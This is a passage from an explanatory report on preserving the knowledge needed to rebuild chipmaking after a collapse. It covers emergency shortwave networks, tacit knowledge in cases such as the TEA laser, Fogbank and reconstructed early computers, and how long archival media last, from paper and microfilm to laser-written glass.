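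Satellites would help at first. *CosmicDancePro* (Basak, Pal and Bhattacherjee, 2026) studied Starlink, the largest satellite internet network, during the strong solar storm of May 2024. Users had slower connections and outages of tens of seconds, but the network kept working, partly because Starlink raised 30 to 40% of the satellites in each group to offset the extra drag from an expanded upper atmosphere. Even in quiet times, Starlink corrects its satellites' orbits every two or three days. If nobody were left to do that, the satellites would sink and burn up within years, so a long-term plan couldn't rely on them.

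Basak and colleagues put the warning time for the particle cloud at one to four days. Operators could use that time to print the registries, fill the fuel tanks and unplug spare radios. X-rays and ultraviolet light from the same eruption arrive in eight minutes and can temporarily black out shortwave, so silence in the first hours wouldn't mean that the other stations had gone off the air.

### Backup radio

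Denkenberger and colleagues propose a shortwave network for a worldwide loss of electricity. Ten large stations would communicate across oceans, and another 4,000 sites would each have a receiver, a laptop, a printer and backup power, all disconnected from the grid until needed. They estimate that the network would cost $5 million and that 80% of the world's people would live within 40 kilometres of a site, about a day's journey without a motor. The coverage estimate rests on an unpublished analysis but is plausible, because 4,000 circles of that radius cover about 13% of the world's land and people are concentrated in a small part of it. The budget looks tight, since it leaves only $1,250 for each of the 4,000 sites even if the ten large stations cost nothing.

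Amateur radio operators could add a great deal. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate of three million worldwide and say half may have shortwave equipment, if other countries resemble the United States. They leave these stations out of their plan because nobody knows how many are unplugged and have their own power. National amateur radio societies could find out cheaply with a survey.

The network would first carry news that a plan exists and instructions for getting food and safe water. Later it could carry recovery records. At 300 bits a second, a 3,000-character page takes 80 seconds, so eight hours of transmission a day would deliver 360 pages to every working site. Most sites could only receive, at least in the early months, and would have no way to request a missing page, so the large stations would have to send everything several times or add error-correcting digits. Each site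 would also need a card taped to the receiver with the frequencies, the hours and the steps for starting the printer, because whoever opened the box might never have used a radio.

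## What written records leave out

A card of instructions may be enough for someone to start a radio, but growing a silicon crystal takes skill that people normally learn by working beside someone who has it. An archivist needs to know whether such tacit knowledge is missing from the record because nobody has written it down yet, or because it can't be written down, in which case more durable documents won't preserve it.

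### Copying a laser

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed physicists trying to copy a new kind of laser. The TEA laser sends electricity through carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure, in pulses too short for a spark to form. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

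In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins asked each one for the names of the others, then checked the list by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and the literature. These checks turned up no other laboratories. Collins interviewed the scientists at length and toured their laboratories, and later did the same at five laboratories in North America. Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or didn't.

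Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried, using sources that included unpublished reports. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Four of the twelve transfers of knowledge that Collins traced involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long period. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

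Some of the missing details were ordinary. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that the wire from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance, the tendency to oppose changes in current. A circuit diagram shows the wire as a line without giving its length, so people working from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire too long, and their lasers failed. A visitor to a working laser would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up next to the electrode.

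Written instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow these instructions could not overcome the difficulties, and Collins estimates that it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. Survivors who had only the modern purity figure for silicon could likewise waste years trying to meet it.

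The study was small, and Collins chose a new experimental field because unwritten skill would be easy to see there. The scientists could also visit one another, so nobody had to spend years working from the articles alone. Some articles were deliberately incomplete, since competing laboratories wanted credit without revealing their methods. Someone writing for survivors would have no such motive, but could still leave out details that nobody knew were important. One of the laser's builders had four conflicting theories of how it worked.

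Collins mentions one later article that was unusually thorough, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances, which survivors of a collapse could not do. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

The delay can be much longer than a few months. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses. Western scientists didn't manage to repeat them until 1999, about twenty years later, and Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

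### Can a technology be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that people could lose a technology even if they kept all its documents. Using historical records and designers' recollections, they conclude that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge as well as on physics. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, that knowledge would disappear. Anyone starting again would be reinventing the weapon more than copying it, so in a qualified sense it would have been uninvented. In The Independent, they add that physicists on the wartime American project expected the design work to be easy, but it needed several thousand staff. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the argument from skills to the materials and institutions a technology needs.

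The same could happen to chipmaking. If a collapse stopped production for forty years, hardly anyone of working age would have made a chip. But MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim is about how hard the second attempt would be, and does not rule out success.

The American government had to make such an attempt with Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear weapons. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found in 2009 that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained. NNSA allowed two years to relearn the process in a new building, but the building opened about a year late. The agency spent $69 million addressing production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late.

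NNSA denied losing the recipe. In its reply, which appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that any complex new production line has such difficulties, though it agreed that the retirements had made the work harder. By then it had been making Fogbank successfully for over a year. GAO also blamed an unrealistic building schedule, a disagreement over safety rules and the agency's failure to use the pilot plant as planned, so lost skill does not explain all of the $69 million. The case supports the qualified version of the uninvention argument, because a rich organisation found the process difficult to recover after a gap of roughly fifteen years, but did recover it.

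### Copying a chip factory

Intel had complete recipes for its chips, and the people who wrote them were still on its staff, but it had trouble moving a process from one factory to another. When its chips had features of 0.8 micrometres, a reliability problem delayed one new factory by three months, and matching the original yield took about a year. Engineers at the new factory had usually made changes that seemed harmless or helpful. In one case, the length of a hose that cooled an electrode had a catastrophic effect.

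Intel responded with a policy called Copy Exactly. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a transcript from Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, an Intel leader explains that every factory has the same paint, tiles, air conditioning, equipment and recipe. The leader told a meeting of 21 people that they could vote on the idea, but that the leader had 22 votes.

Intel's engineers compare the old and new factories at four levels: what goes into each machine, what comes out of each step, how test circuits behave, and how the finished chips perform. If a measurement differs, they must find the cause rather than compensate by adjusting something else. After one move, they traced a subtle fault in the wiring to a typing error in a recipe. This took only a week because there were few other differences to investigate.

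Survivors couldn't copy a lost factory down to its hoses, but they might not need to. Intel adopted its policy of exact copying for features smaller than a micrometre. At 1.5 micrometres, a small group of experts had usually been able to move a process to another factory with few rules and sort out any problems there. The 10-micrometre process that suits a rebuilt industry should tolerate even larger differences between factories, though survivors would have to manage without the experts.

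### Three machines rebuilt from records

Museums and volunteers have built several early computing machines from incomplete records. Their work is some of the best evidence of what people can build from old documents.

| | Difference Engine No. 2 | Colossus | EDSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Designed 1847–49, never built | Wartime codebreaking computer | Valve computer, built 1947–49 |
| Records at the start | 20 main drawings, almost no explanation | Eight photographs, fragments of circuit diagrams | Photographs, notebooks, an incomplete report, a few circuit diagrams |
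| Time to rebuild | 1986 to 2002 | 1993 to 2007 | Begun in 2011, unfinished in March 2024 |
| Modern help | Machining, welding, analysis of old bronze | Computer-aided drawing | Simulation, new electronic parts, a different kind of memory |

Charles Babbage's drawings for Difference Engine No. 2, a mechanical calculator, showed the parts and how they fitted together, but not in enough detail to manufacture them. Doron Swade, who is known for the machine's construction, describes the work in *Making IT Work* (Campbell-Kelly, 2017), a collection of conference papers. The builders analysed bronze from parts that Babbage had used in the 1820s to find suitable grades, and welded pieces that he would have forged. Nobody fully understood the purpose of two horns on the levers that carry digits, but the builders made them as drawn. When the machine ran, the horns, which a simplified copy might have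 left out, turned out to protect the calculation from errors.

Colossus had about 2,500 valves, and its original mechanical drawings were burnt in 1960. *The Colossus Rebuild Project* describes how Sale began with photographs from 1945 and scraps of circuit diagrams that engineers had kept illegally. In another account, Sale describes spending three months turning the photographs into drawings of the frames. The photographs didn't show the details of the paper-tape reader, so Sale redesigned it with Arnold Lynch, who had designed the original in 1942 and was by then well into his eighties. Another wartime engineer, Allen Coombs, handed over notes that Sale says "really made the rebuild possible". American reports released in the 1990s explained how people had used the machine.

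The team salvaged parts from old telephone exchanges and bought valves from dealers. Even with this help, Sale once matched a set of switches with the wrong circuits, and a colleague spent nearly six months rewiring them. In *The Colossus Mk2 Rebuild*, Sale puts the total at more than 6,000 days of volunteer work over ten years, or about 27 years for one full-time worker. By then the machine could do most of its codebreaking work. The fully working version was unveiled in November 2007, according to Google Arts & Culture.

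No definitive record shows EDSAC's final circuits or layout, according to The National Museum of Computing, where volunteers are building a replica. Its designer, Maurice Wilkes, had thought the archive kept at Cambridge would be enough to reconstruct it. Of about 65 types of chassis, the metal shelves that hold the valves, only one survives. In DatacenterDynamics's *Rebuilding EDSAC*, the project's manager, Andrew Herbert, compared the work to a jigsaw puzzle with half the pieces missing. The team first simulated the machine's logic on a modern computer, which exposed gaps in the old report and places where signals needed extra delays.

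Silicon UK reported at the start that the EDSAC reconstruction would take at least three to four years. In March 2024, *Reconstructing EDSAC* (Herbert, 2024) listed 140 of the 142 chassis as built and tested, but the volunteers were still getting the main memory to work and building the input and output. Wilkes's team had invented and built the original in about two years, but they worked on it as their job and did not have to make it match old photographs.

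Much of the difficulty of rebuilding EDSAC lies in its valve circuits. *Celebrating EDSAC* (2026), from Cambridge University's Department of Computer Science and Technology, explains that the voltages for 0 and 1 differ from circuit to circuit. The museum says the hardest problems are probably the shape and timing of the pulses. Microsoft's *The EDSAC Replica Project*, a summary of Herbert's talk, calls building digital circuits from valves a "lost art". Younger volunteers had to learn it from people in their sixties and seventies.

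The team replaced the mercury in the memory with nickel wire because mercury was expensive and hazardous. They also used new resistors and capacitors, since old ones were unreliable. For safety, they added an earth wire along each chassis instead of earthing through the chassis itself, but the wires acted as aerials and picked up electrical noise. Surprisingly, fewer than one in ten of the old valves were faulty, even though some dated from 1943.

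People also tend not to record parts they consider ordinary. University of Manchester staff and volunteers who rebuilt the Baby, the university's 1948 computer, could find no pictures or documents of its power supplies. They guessed that the originals were standard telephone equipment, which would be much harder to guess in a society without telephones.

All these builders had shops, electricity and modern computers, so their task was far easier than survivors' would be. But the records they used weren't written to help people rebuild the machines, and a good archive could be much more useful. The Colossus team depended on the original engineers, as did the people who recovered the ARPANET's router program. The EDSAC reconstruction is closer to a test of records alone, because the machine's pioneers had all died by the time of the feasibility study. That reconstruction was still unfinished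 after more than twelve years.

### Why a second attempt can be faster

Knowing that something is possible is a large advantage. The Canadians built the first TEA laser after others had told them, in writing and in person, that it could not work. Later builders knew that it worked and roughly how. Collins notes that one British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, so they may have worked out much of it themselves. Published designs can also help, as they did when two other universities copied Hacker Fab's chip-printing machine.

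Engineers can work out a chip's circuit from a working sample by removing its layers one at a time, photographing each and tracing the connections. East Germany produced an unlicensed copy of the Z80 processor about four years after the original came out. Survivors with a salvaged Z80 could trace its circuit without any drawings, because its features are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. But a finished chip doesn't show how hot the furnace was or how long the wafer was in it. East Germany could work that out because it already had a chip industry.

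Newcomers to chip-making have also caught up quickly. In 1983 Samsung, a South Korean company that had previously made simpler chips, entered the computer memory market. It licensed a 64-kilobit design from the American company Micron, sent engineers abroad for training, and had a working chip by the end of the year. It was still several years behind the leaders, but in 1992 it was among the first to develop a 64-megabit chip. Samsung could buy machines and pure silicon, and could hire Korean engineers who had worked in the United States. Its success is therefore weak evidence that people can learn chip-making from written records, although it is good evidence that they learn fast from teachers.

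### Keeping a skill in a small group

Survivors who relearned a skill could lose it again. In Joseph Henrich's model of skill loss, doubling the number of learners raises the best person's skill by only about 0.7β, while a fall from 1,000 learners to ten lowers it by 4.6β, where β measures how much learners' copies of the skill vary.

The relevant population is the people learning the particular skill, who could be very few even in a large country. With five people learning to grow crystals, 0.577 + ln 5 is about 2.2, so their skill would decline if α, the typical shortfall in copying, were more than 2.2 times β. With fifty learners, the limit would be about 4.5 times β.

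Other researchers dispute the model's account of why some societies have simpler tools. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on the conditions in which they find food than on population size. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that larger populations in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools, as Henrich's model predicts, but they compared only ten societies. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues concluded that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity. They also questioned whether people learn from the best expert, since many learn from their parents.

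For chip-making, a more important weakness is that the model has no separate step in which learners test and correct their work. A workshop can count its working chips, so its staff would notice a decline and could look for the cause. Stopping production for a generation would be much more dangerous.

### Recording more of the skill

A failure log would fill many of the gaps that Collins found. For each problem, engineers would record what they saw, what they tried and what caused it. They should also list shortcuts that did no harm, such as the banister rail. They need to write the log as they work, because they forget small changes. Swade notes in Campbell-Kelly's collection that the documents for old computers often don't match the final machines.

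Acceptance tests would let survivors find mistakes without an expert. For each step, the record should give a measurement to make, the acceptable range, and what a result outside that range probably means. Suppose a process has 20 settings, two of which are wrong, and the only test is whether the finished chip works. At twelve hours a run, as for Sam Zeloof's first home-made chip, trying all 190 possible pairs would take 95 days of continuous work. A test after each step would usually catch the two mistakes separately.

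Reference samples would make those tests easier. The archive could include a set of wafers, each removed from the process after a different step, so that survivors could compare their own wafers with them under a microscope. One wafer could carry strips of oxide of different known thicknesses. The strips' colours come from how the oxide reflects light, so they wouldn't fade as a printed chart would. Pieces of silicon with known resistance would let workers check their meters. The samples would need dry, sealed containers, and the written record should still make sense without them.

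Video can show things that the person doing the work would never think to mention. A 1951 film helped the EDSAC team by showing how people had prepared and run programs, and a retired television producer has filmed many of the volunteers' own meetings and working sessions. An archive should also print key frames with captions, since survivors might not be able to play the video. But film can't record touch. Swade writes that someone cranking the Difference Engine feels a jolt as its locks move in and out. A viewer could hear the locks but couldn't feel the jolt, or the resistance of a valve's glass as a glassblower works it.

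Apprenticeships can pass on that kind of feel. Carpenters at Ise, in Japan, rebuild the main shrine every twenty years, which gives each generation a chance to learn from the last. A few small workshops could similarly keep 1970s chip-making alive by making chips for teaching or for repairing old machines. But apprenticeships need a stable society. Rebuilding at Ise stopped for more than 120 years during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and written records would have to cover a gap like that.

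A drill is the most direct way to test whether they can. The organisers would give a team only the archive and the materials it lists as available to survivors. The team could not use the internet or contact the authors, and would write down every question it wanted to ask. The authors would add the answers to the archive, and a new team would try, since the first would have learned too much to be a fair test. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) studied psychologists repeating earlier experiments and found that the work makes researchers think about what counts as the same experiment and what skills it needs. A drill should bring out hidden assumptions in much the same way.

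Running two teams separately would also give an estimate of how many gaps remain. If one team finds 40 gaps, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. Between them the teams have found 50, so about ten are left. The method assumes that every gap is equally easy to find and that the teams find them independently. But both teams would have grown up with computers and electricity and would miss some of the same gaps, so the true number would probably be higher. Choosing people with no technical training for one team would help reduce this overlap in what they miss.

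Each drill can cover one step in the chain from quartz to chips. A team could spend a month trying to make trichlorosilane, or a week growing oxide on a wafer, for far less than a complete factory would cost. The 1970s chip process should come first, because engineers who worked on it may still be able to answer a team's questions after a drill. One who was 25 when Intel designed the 4004 would now be about 81. Sale began rebuilding Colossus with family money for the same reason, since there might soon have been nobody alive who remembered it.

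## How long paper, film, ceramic, glass and disks last

Instructions tested in a drill must also stay legible until someone needs them, and archivists can choose from at least ten storage materials. The table compares these materials by lifetime, capacity per litre, cost, and the equipment needed to write and read them. A page here means 3,000 characters of plain text, or 3 kilobytes, so a terabyte (TB, a million million bytes) holds about 330 million pages.

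| Medium | Lifetime | Per litre | Cost | To write | To read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid-free paper | 500 years or more | 320 pages | 2 to 5 cents a page | Printer or press | Eye |
| Polyester microfilm | 500 years (maker's claim) | 35,000 pages | 5 to 10 cents a page | Camera, developing bath | Lens |
| Etched nickel | 2,000 to 10,000 years (maker's claim) | 200,000 pages | $1.85 a page in 2008 | Laser or ion beam, plating bath | Microscope |
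| Ceramic tablet | A million years (maker's aim) | 4,000 to 8,000 pages | No standard price | Laser, glaze, kiln | Magnifier |
| Piql film | 500 to 1,000 years (maker's claim) | 30 gigabytes | No standard price | Film recorder | Lens for text, camera and computer for data |
| Laser-written glass | Over 10,000 years (maker's claim) | 70 to 170 TB | Not on sale | Very fast pulsed laser | Automated microscope, computer |
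| DNA | About 2,000 years in glass beads (researchers' forecast) | Over 100 million TB in principle | About $3,500 a megabyte in 2017 | DNA synthesiser | DNA sequencer, computer |
| Magnetic tape | 10 to 30 years, perhaps longer | 80 TB | $2 to $5 a TB | Tape drive, computer | The same |
| Hard disk | 5 to 10 years | 100 TB | $15 a TB | Computer | Computer |
| Flash | 5 to 10 years in use | 1,000 TB | $70 a TB | Computer | Computer |

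The capacities are rough and mostly leave out boxes and padding, though the nickel figure includes a case one centimetre thick. The costs per page for paper and microfilm are estimates. The costs for tape, disk and flash are 2025 figures from *Data Storage Trends* (2026) by Lauhoff and Shahidi, who work in IBM's tape business. Their $2 figure for tape is for data that compresses well. Demand from AI has since pushed up the prices of disks and flash, according to *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026).

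### From weeks in an oven to centuries on a shelf

Nobody can wait 500 years to check a claim of 500 years, so laboratories heat samples until they fail and calculate how long the same damage would take at a normal temperature. Chemical reactions run faster when it is warm because more molecules have enough energy to react. In 1889 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius described this with a law:

rate = A exp(−Ea/kT)

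As in Black's equation for the wear of chip wiring, Ea is the activation energy (here, the energy that molecules need in order to react), T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant. A depends on the reaction, but cancels out when comparing two temperatures if the material fails after a fixed amount of reaction:

life when cool / life when hot = exp[(Ea/k)(1/Tcool − 1/Thot)]

If the activation energy is 1 electronvolt, a year in an oven at 80 °C (353 K) ages a record as much as about 3,400 years in a vault at 10 °C (283 K). The difference between 1/283 and 1/353 is 0.0007, and multiplying it by Ea/k, which is 11,600, gives an exponent of 8.12. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, the exponent is 5.69 and a year in the oven is equivalent to only about 300 years in the vault.

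Experimenters find the activation energy by testing at two or more temperatures:

Ea = k ln(t1/t2) / (1/T1 − 1/T2)

Suppose a film lasts 100 days at 80 °C and 40 days at 90 °C. The formula gives an activation energy of 1 electronvolt and a life of about 1,000 years at 10 °C. If the film had lasted 53 days at 90 °C, the formula would give 0.7 electronvolts and about 80 years. Samples of the same material can easily differ by 13 days in one test, which is enough to change the forecast twelvefold.

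Hot tests can also miss the reaction that does most of the damage in cool storage. Suppose a second reaction, with an activation energy of 0.5 electronvolts, does only 5% of the damage at 80 °C. Cooling slows it much less than the main reaction, so at 10 °C it would do about three-quarters of the damage, and the true life would be about 900 years instead of the predicted 3,400.

Longer tests at lower temperatures reduce both problems. Adelstein, Reilly and Emmings, in *Stability of Photographic Film*, measured film kept at 50 °C for ten years. The same uncertainty of 0.3 electronvolts changes a forecast for 10 °C by a factor of less than five when the test is run at 50 °C, compared with eleven at 80 °C. Even so, *Topics in Photographic Preservation* (1993) likens such forecasts to the dates on milk cartons and describes them as ball-park figures, more reliable for comparing storage conditions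 than for predicting a number of years.

### Paper

Paper is made of cellulose, long chains of sugar molecules from plants. Acid and moisture break the chains, which makes the sheet brittle, and this reaction produces more acid. Before the mid-nineteenth century, Western papermakers used cotton and linen rags, whose long fibres stay strong. The Library of Congress's *The Deterioration and Preservation of Paper* explains that wood pulp has shorter fibres, and that until the 1980s manufacturers usually treated it with a chemical that forms sulphuric acid in damp air. A book from 1520 may therefore be in better condition than one from 1950.

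Modern permanent paper contains an alkaline filler, usually chalk, which neutralises acid as it forms. The American standard Z39.48 is a more reliable guide for buyers than the words "acid-free". University of Oregon Libraries' *What's the big deal about brittle books?* gives the requirements as less than 1% lignin (the part of wood that makes newsprint turn brown) and an alkaline reserve of 2 to 3%, and warns that papers sold as acid-free often fail on both. Carbon-based printing ink and laser toner hardly fade, but the dyes in many inkjet cartridges do.

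In the 1940s William Barrow used high-temperature tests to predict how long papers would last, but his predictions were wrong. For a later Library of Congress programme, *Improved Traditional Paper Accelerated Aging Tests*, researchers heated acidic and alkaline versions of three kinds of paper as hanging sheets, in stacks and in sealed glass tubes. The sealed samples broke down most like naturally aged paper, probably because the acids could not escape. The researchers still concluded that results from high temperatures can't be extrapolated accurately to room temperature. The Library's general guide, however, calls well-designed tests reliable. Both could be right if the tests can show which papers will last longer but can't accurately predict when they will fail.

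Old books are better evidence of how long paper lasts than ageing tests in ovens. The Long Now Foundation's *Very Long-Term Backup* cites a paper book from about the year 256 and argues that well-made paper can easily last 1,000 years and probably 2,000. But this evidence leaves out the books that fell apart, so 500 years is a safer figure for planning. The Library of Congress (2022) says its cool stores slow decay at least fourfold, which matches the Arrhenius law for a drop from 20 °C to 10 °C with an activation energy of 1 electronvolt. Fire, floods, mould and insects destroy good paper as quickly as bad.

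### Film

Microfilm has a plastic base coated with gelatine, and grains of silver in the gelatine form the picture. Fumes from paint or cheap cardboard attack the silver and leave coloured spots, and mould eats damp gelatine. The base has caused the most trouble. Most manufacturers used cellulose acetate for it from the 1930s until the mid-1990s, according to Fujifilm (2020). Acetate slowly releases acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. The film then shrinks and turns brittle, and the fumes can damage nearby reels.

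Archives expected acetate film made in 1950 and kept in recommended conditions to reach the start of this "vinegar syndrome" in about 2400. *Historical films may be decaying much faster than we thought* (Ahmad, 2020) describes a new model in which it could start after as little as 70 years instead of 450. The older forecasts assumed that the acid had no effect on the reaction until it reached a certain level. In the new model, the acid speeds up its own production from the start, especially in a closed can. The study behind the article, *Are we overestimating the permanence of cellulose triacetate cinematographic films?*, fitted the model to tests at 70 to 100 °C, and the model then matched separate measurements at 21 and 35 °C well. The new figure is still a forecast, and it is for the start of the syndrome rather than the loss of the pictures. If it is right, the older forecasts for one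 of the most studied materials in archiving were up to about six times too long, which is a reason to be wary of first estimates for new materials.

Polyester, the modern film base, has no acetate to release. Fujifilm claims up to 500 years for polyester microfilm under recommended conditions. In independent work, Adelstein, Reilly and colleagues report in *Stability of Cellulose Ester Base Photographic Film* that long tests confirmed polyester's long life and that drier storage extends it. An archive should therefore specify silver images on polyester and keep the film cool and dry.

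Piql's film also has silver on polyester, so it should decay in much the same way. It differs in what the company prints on it, which can be data encoded as black and white squares, pages of ordinary text, or both. A 950-metre reel holds about 120 gigabytes of data.

### Nickel and ceramic

The makers of the Rosetta Disk etched pages into silicon, then plated the silicon with nickel to make a metal cast of the text. The Rosetta Project's *Rosetta Wearable Disk* describes a newer and cheaper process, in which a laser writes the pages onto a light-sensitive coating on glass before the plating. Each page is 0.4 millimetres across, and reading it requires a microscope that magnifies 500 to 750 times. Opticians could make such microscopes in the nineteenth century, so needing one is a far smaller obstacle than needing a computer.

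Nickel doesn't rot or burn, and a thin layer of oxide protects it from ordinary air, though salt and acids can still pit it. The letters stand only about 100 nanometres above the surface, a thousandth of the thickness of a sheet of paper, so wiping the disk with a gritty cloth could erase text. The estimate of 2,000 to 10,000 years came from Norsam, the company that offered the process. Norsam also promised 350,000 pages on a disk, but the finished disk has 13,500. TÜV NORD's *One tiny storage medium for humankind* describes a similar nickel disk as lasting millions of years, but in space, where there is no water, salt or oxygen to corrode it.

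Ceramic has a better historical record than nickel, because archaeologists regularly dig up pottery that is thousands of years old. Fired clay has nothing left to burn or rust. Acidic groundwater can slowly corrode a glaze, and tablets can break, but the pieces are still legible. The Austrian ceramicist Martin Kunze has developed a "ceramic microfilm" for the Memory of Mankind archive. According to the American Ceramic Society's *Ceramic tablets may help preserve the world's knowledge for future generations*, a laser engraves the text, which is covered by a glaze that withstands acids, alkalis and 1,300 °C. The print has five lines to the millimetre, about as small as on ordinary microfilm, and is readable with a tenfold magnifier.

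The stated capacity of five million characters on a tablet 20 centimetres square looks like a maximum. At five lines to the millimetre, one side holds 1,000 lines, and letters of normal proportions would fit about 2,400 to a line, or 2.4 million in all. The society also says that a book on ceramic microfilm takes up a two-hundredth of its printed volume, which would require tablets roughly half a millimetre thick. On tablets five millimetres thick, like a wall tile, the book would take up between a twelfth and a twenty-fifth of its printed volume.

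### A disk designed for a million years

De Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, tried to design a disk that could outlast humanity. In *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium* (2013), they used tungsten for the marks because it melts at about 3,400 °C, and sealed them in silicon nitride, a hard, transparent ceramic.

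They began by calculating how firmly the marks had to stay in place. An energy barrier ΔE separates an intact bit from a damaged one. Heat gives the bit f0 chances a second to cross the barrier, and each attempt succeeds with probability exp(−ΔE/kT). After a time t, the probability of damage is

P = 1 − exp[−t f0 exp(−ΔE/kT)]

When P is small, it is close to t f0 exp(−ΔE/kT). Keeping it below a limit α therefore requires

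ΔE/kT > ln(t f0/α)

De Vries and colleagues set f0 at a billion a second, a value for magnetic particles, and α at one bit in 100,000, which error-correcting codes can easily repair. To last a million years, or 3.2 × 10^13 seconds, data needs a barrier of at least 63 kT. A billion years requires at least 70 kT, or 1.8 electronvolts at room temperature. Such long lifetimes look achievable in theory because a barrier only 11% higher makes the data last a thousand times longer. By the same formula, a sample that survives an hour at roughly 170 to 190 °C, depending on the error rate, should last a million years at 27 °C.

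One of the group's two kinds of sample carried tungsten lines 100 nanometres wide, to imitate dense data. An electron microscope showed no damage to a sample after an hour at 200 °C, and other samples survived 450 °C and 575 °C. After four hours at 650 °C, the upper nitride layer had peeled, and whiskers rich in tungsten and oxygen had grown out of it. Four hours at 1,100 °C, a temperature that a house fire can reach in places, destroyed the lines completely.

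The other sample had a centimetre-sized QR code, the square barcode that phones read, with each dot made up of much smaller QR codes. The group heated it to 240, 340 and 440 °C, and fewer of the small codes were readable after each step. The tungsten was still there, but the nitride above it had cracked, which changed the colours under white light, so the simple decoding program failed to read some codes. When the group repaired the corner patterns of damaged codes by hand, the program could read them again.

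The oven test is weak evidence that the disk would last a million years. The machine that deposited the upper nitride layer ran at about 300 °C, so an hour at 200 °C was gentler than the disk's manufacture. Looking for visible damage also can't establish the one-in-a-million error rate that the formula depends on. De Vries and colleagues note that, by the same theory, surviving 575 °C for an hour would "prove" a life of 9 × 10^29 years, which they call highly unlikely. Damage might happen in several small steps, each with a lower energy barrier. Cracking and oxygen damaged the samples long before the tungsten atoms could move, and the group expected erosion, fractures and vandalism to matter more than heat.

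### Project Silica

Microsoft's Project Silica, which ran from 2017 to 2025, used a femtosecond laser to store data inside glass. The laser's pulses last around a millionth of a billionth of a second and are intense enough to alter the glass at the focus while leaving the glass above it unchanged. The machine can write hundreds of layers in a plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick by moving the focus up and down. The team published its main results in *Nature* in February 2026, and *Microsoft's Project Silica* (2026) quotes them at length.

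The team writes two kinds of mark, called voxels. In fused silica, a very pure glass, the pulse leaves a tiny elongated hole, and the direction of the hole changes how it affects light. The machine chooses among eight directions, so each mark can store three bits. In borosilicate, the glass used for oven dishes, the pulse changes how much the glass slows light at that spot. The machine uses four pulse energies to make marks of four different strengths, so each mark can store two bits.

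| | Fused silica | Borosilicate |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 301 | 258 |
| Usable capacity | 4.84 TB | 2.02 TB |
| Speed with one beam | 25.6 million bits a second | 18.4 million bits a second |
| Time to fill a plate | 17.5 days | 10.2 days |
| Cameras in the reader | Three or four | One |

The laser fires ten million times a second and makes one mark per pulse. In borosilicate, it would write 20 million bits a second, of which 92% remain after allowing for errors. Splitting the laser into four beams raised the speed to 65.9 million bits a second, which would fill a borosilicate plate in under three days. The team's simulations suggest that 16 or more beams could work without overheating the glass.

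A microscope reads a borosilicate plate by focusing on one layer at a time and turning the small delays in the light into differences in brightness, which a camera records. The marks are about half a micrometre apart and the layers about seven micrometres apart, so each image also contains blur from neighbouring marks. A machine-learning program, trained on known patterns, works out which of the four strengths each mark has. Survivors could not read the plate by eye, so they would need the optics, a motorised stage accurate to a fraction of a micrometre, a computer, and either the trained program or enough known examples to train another.

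To test ageing, the team heated written borosilicate glass to 440–500 °C and shone visible light through it. The marks scatter some of the light into a pattern that weakens as they fade, so the team could track the decay without destroying the sample. Extrapolating with the Arrhenius law, they estimated that the marks would last over 10,000 years at 290 °C.

This forecast has a larger safety margin than most because it is for a plate at 290 °C. Cooling the plate to 20 °C would multiply its life by about 13,000, even if the activation energy were only 0.5 electronvolts. Heat is therefore unlikely to erase a plate at room temperature unless a different process dominates at that temperature. But the test didn't cover mechanical stress or chemical corrosion, as project leader Richard Black acknowledges in *Laser-written glass plates could store data for thousands of years* (Dumé, 2026), so a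 plate could be lost much sooner if someone drops it. Dumé also presents the 4.8 TB capacity and the 10,000-year life together, although the capacity is for fused silica and the published ageing test used borosilicate.

Nobody can buy Project Silica's glass storage system. Black (2026) says in *Project Silica*, a set of slides for a Library of Congress meeting, that the laser is the only obstacle to a commercial product. *Microsoft's Project Silica* predicts that the system will fail commercially anyway, because archives are too small a market to make such lasers cheap and tape is already established. If that is right, few reading machines will ever exist, and survivors would be unlikely to find one.

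### Tape, disks, flash and DNA

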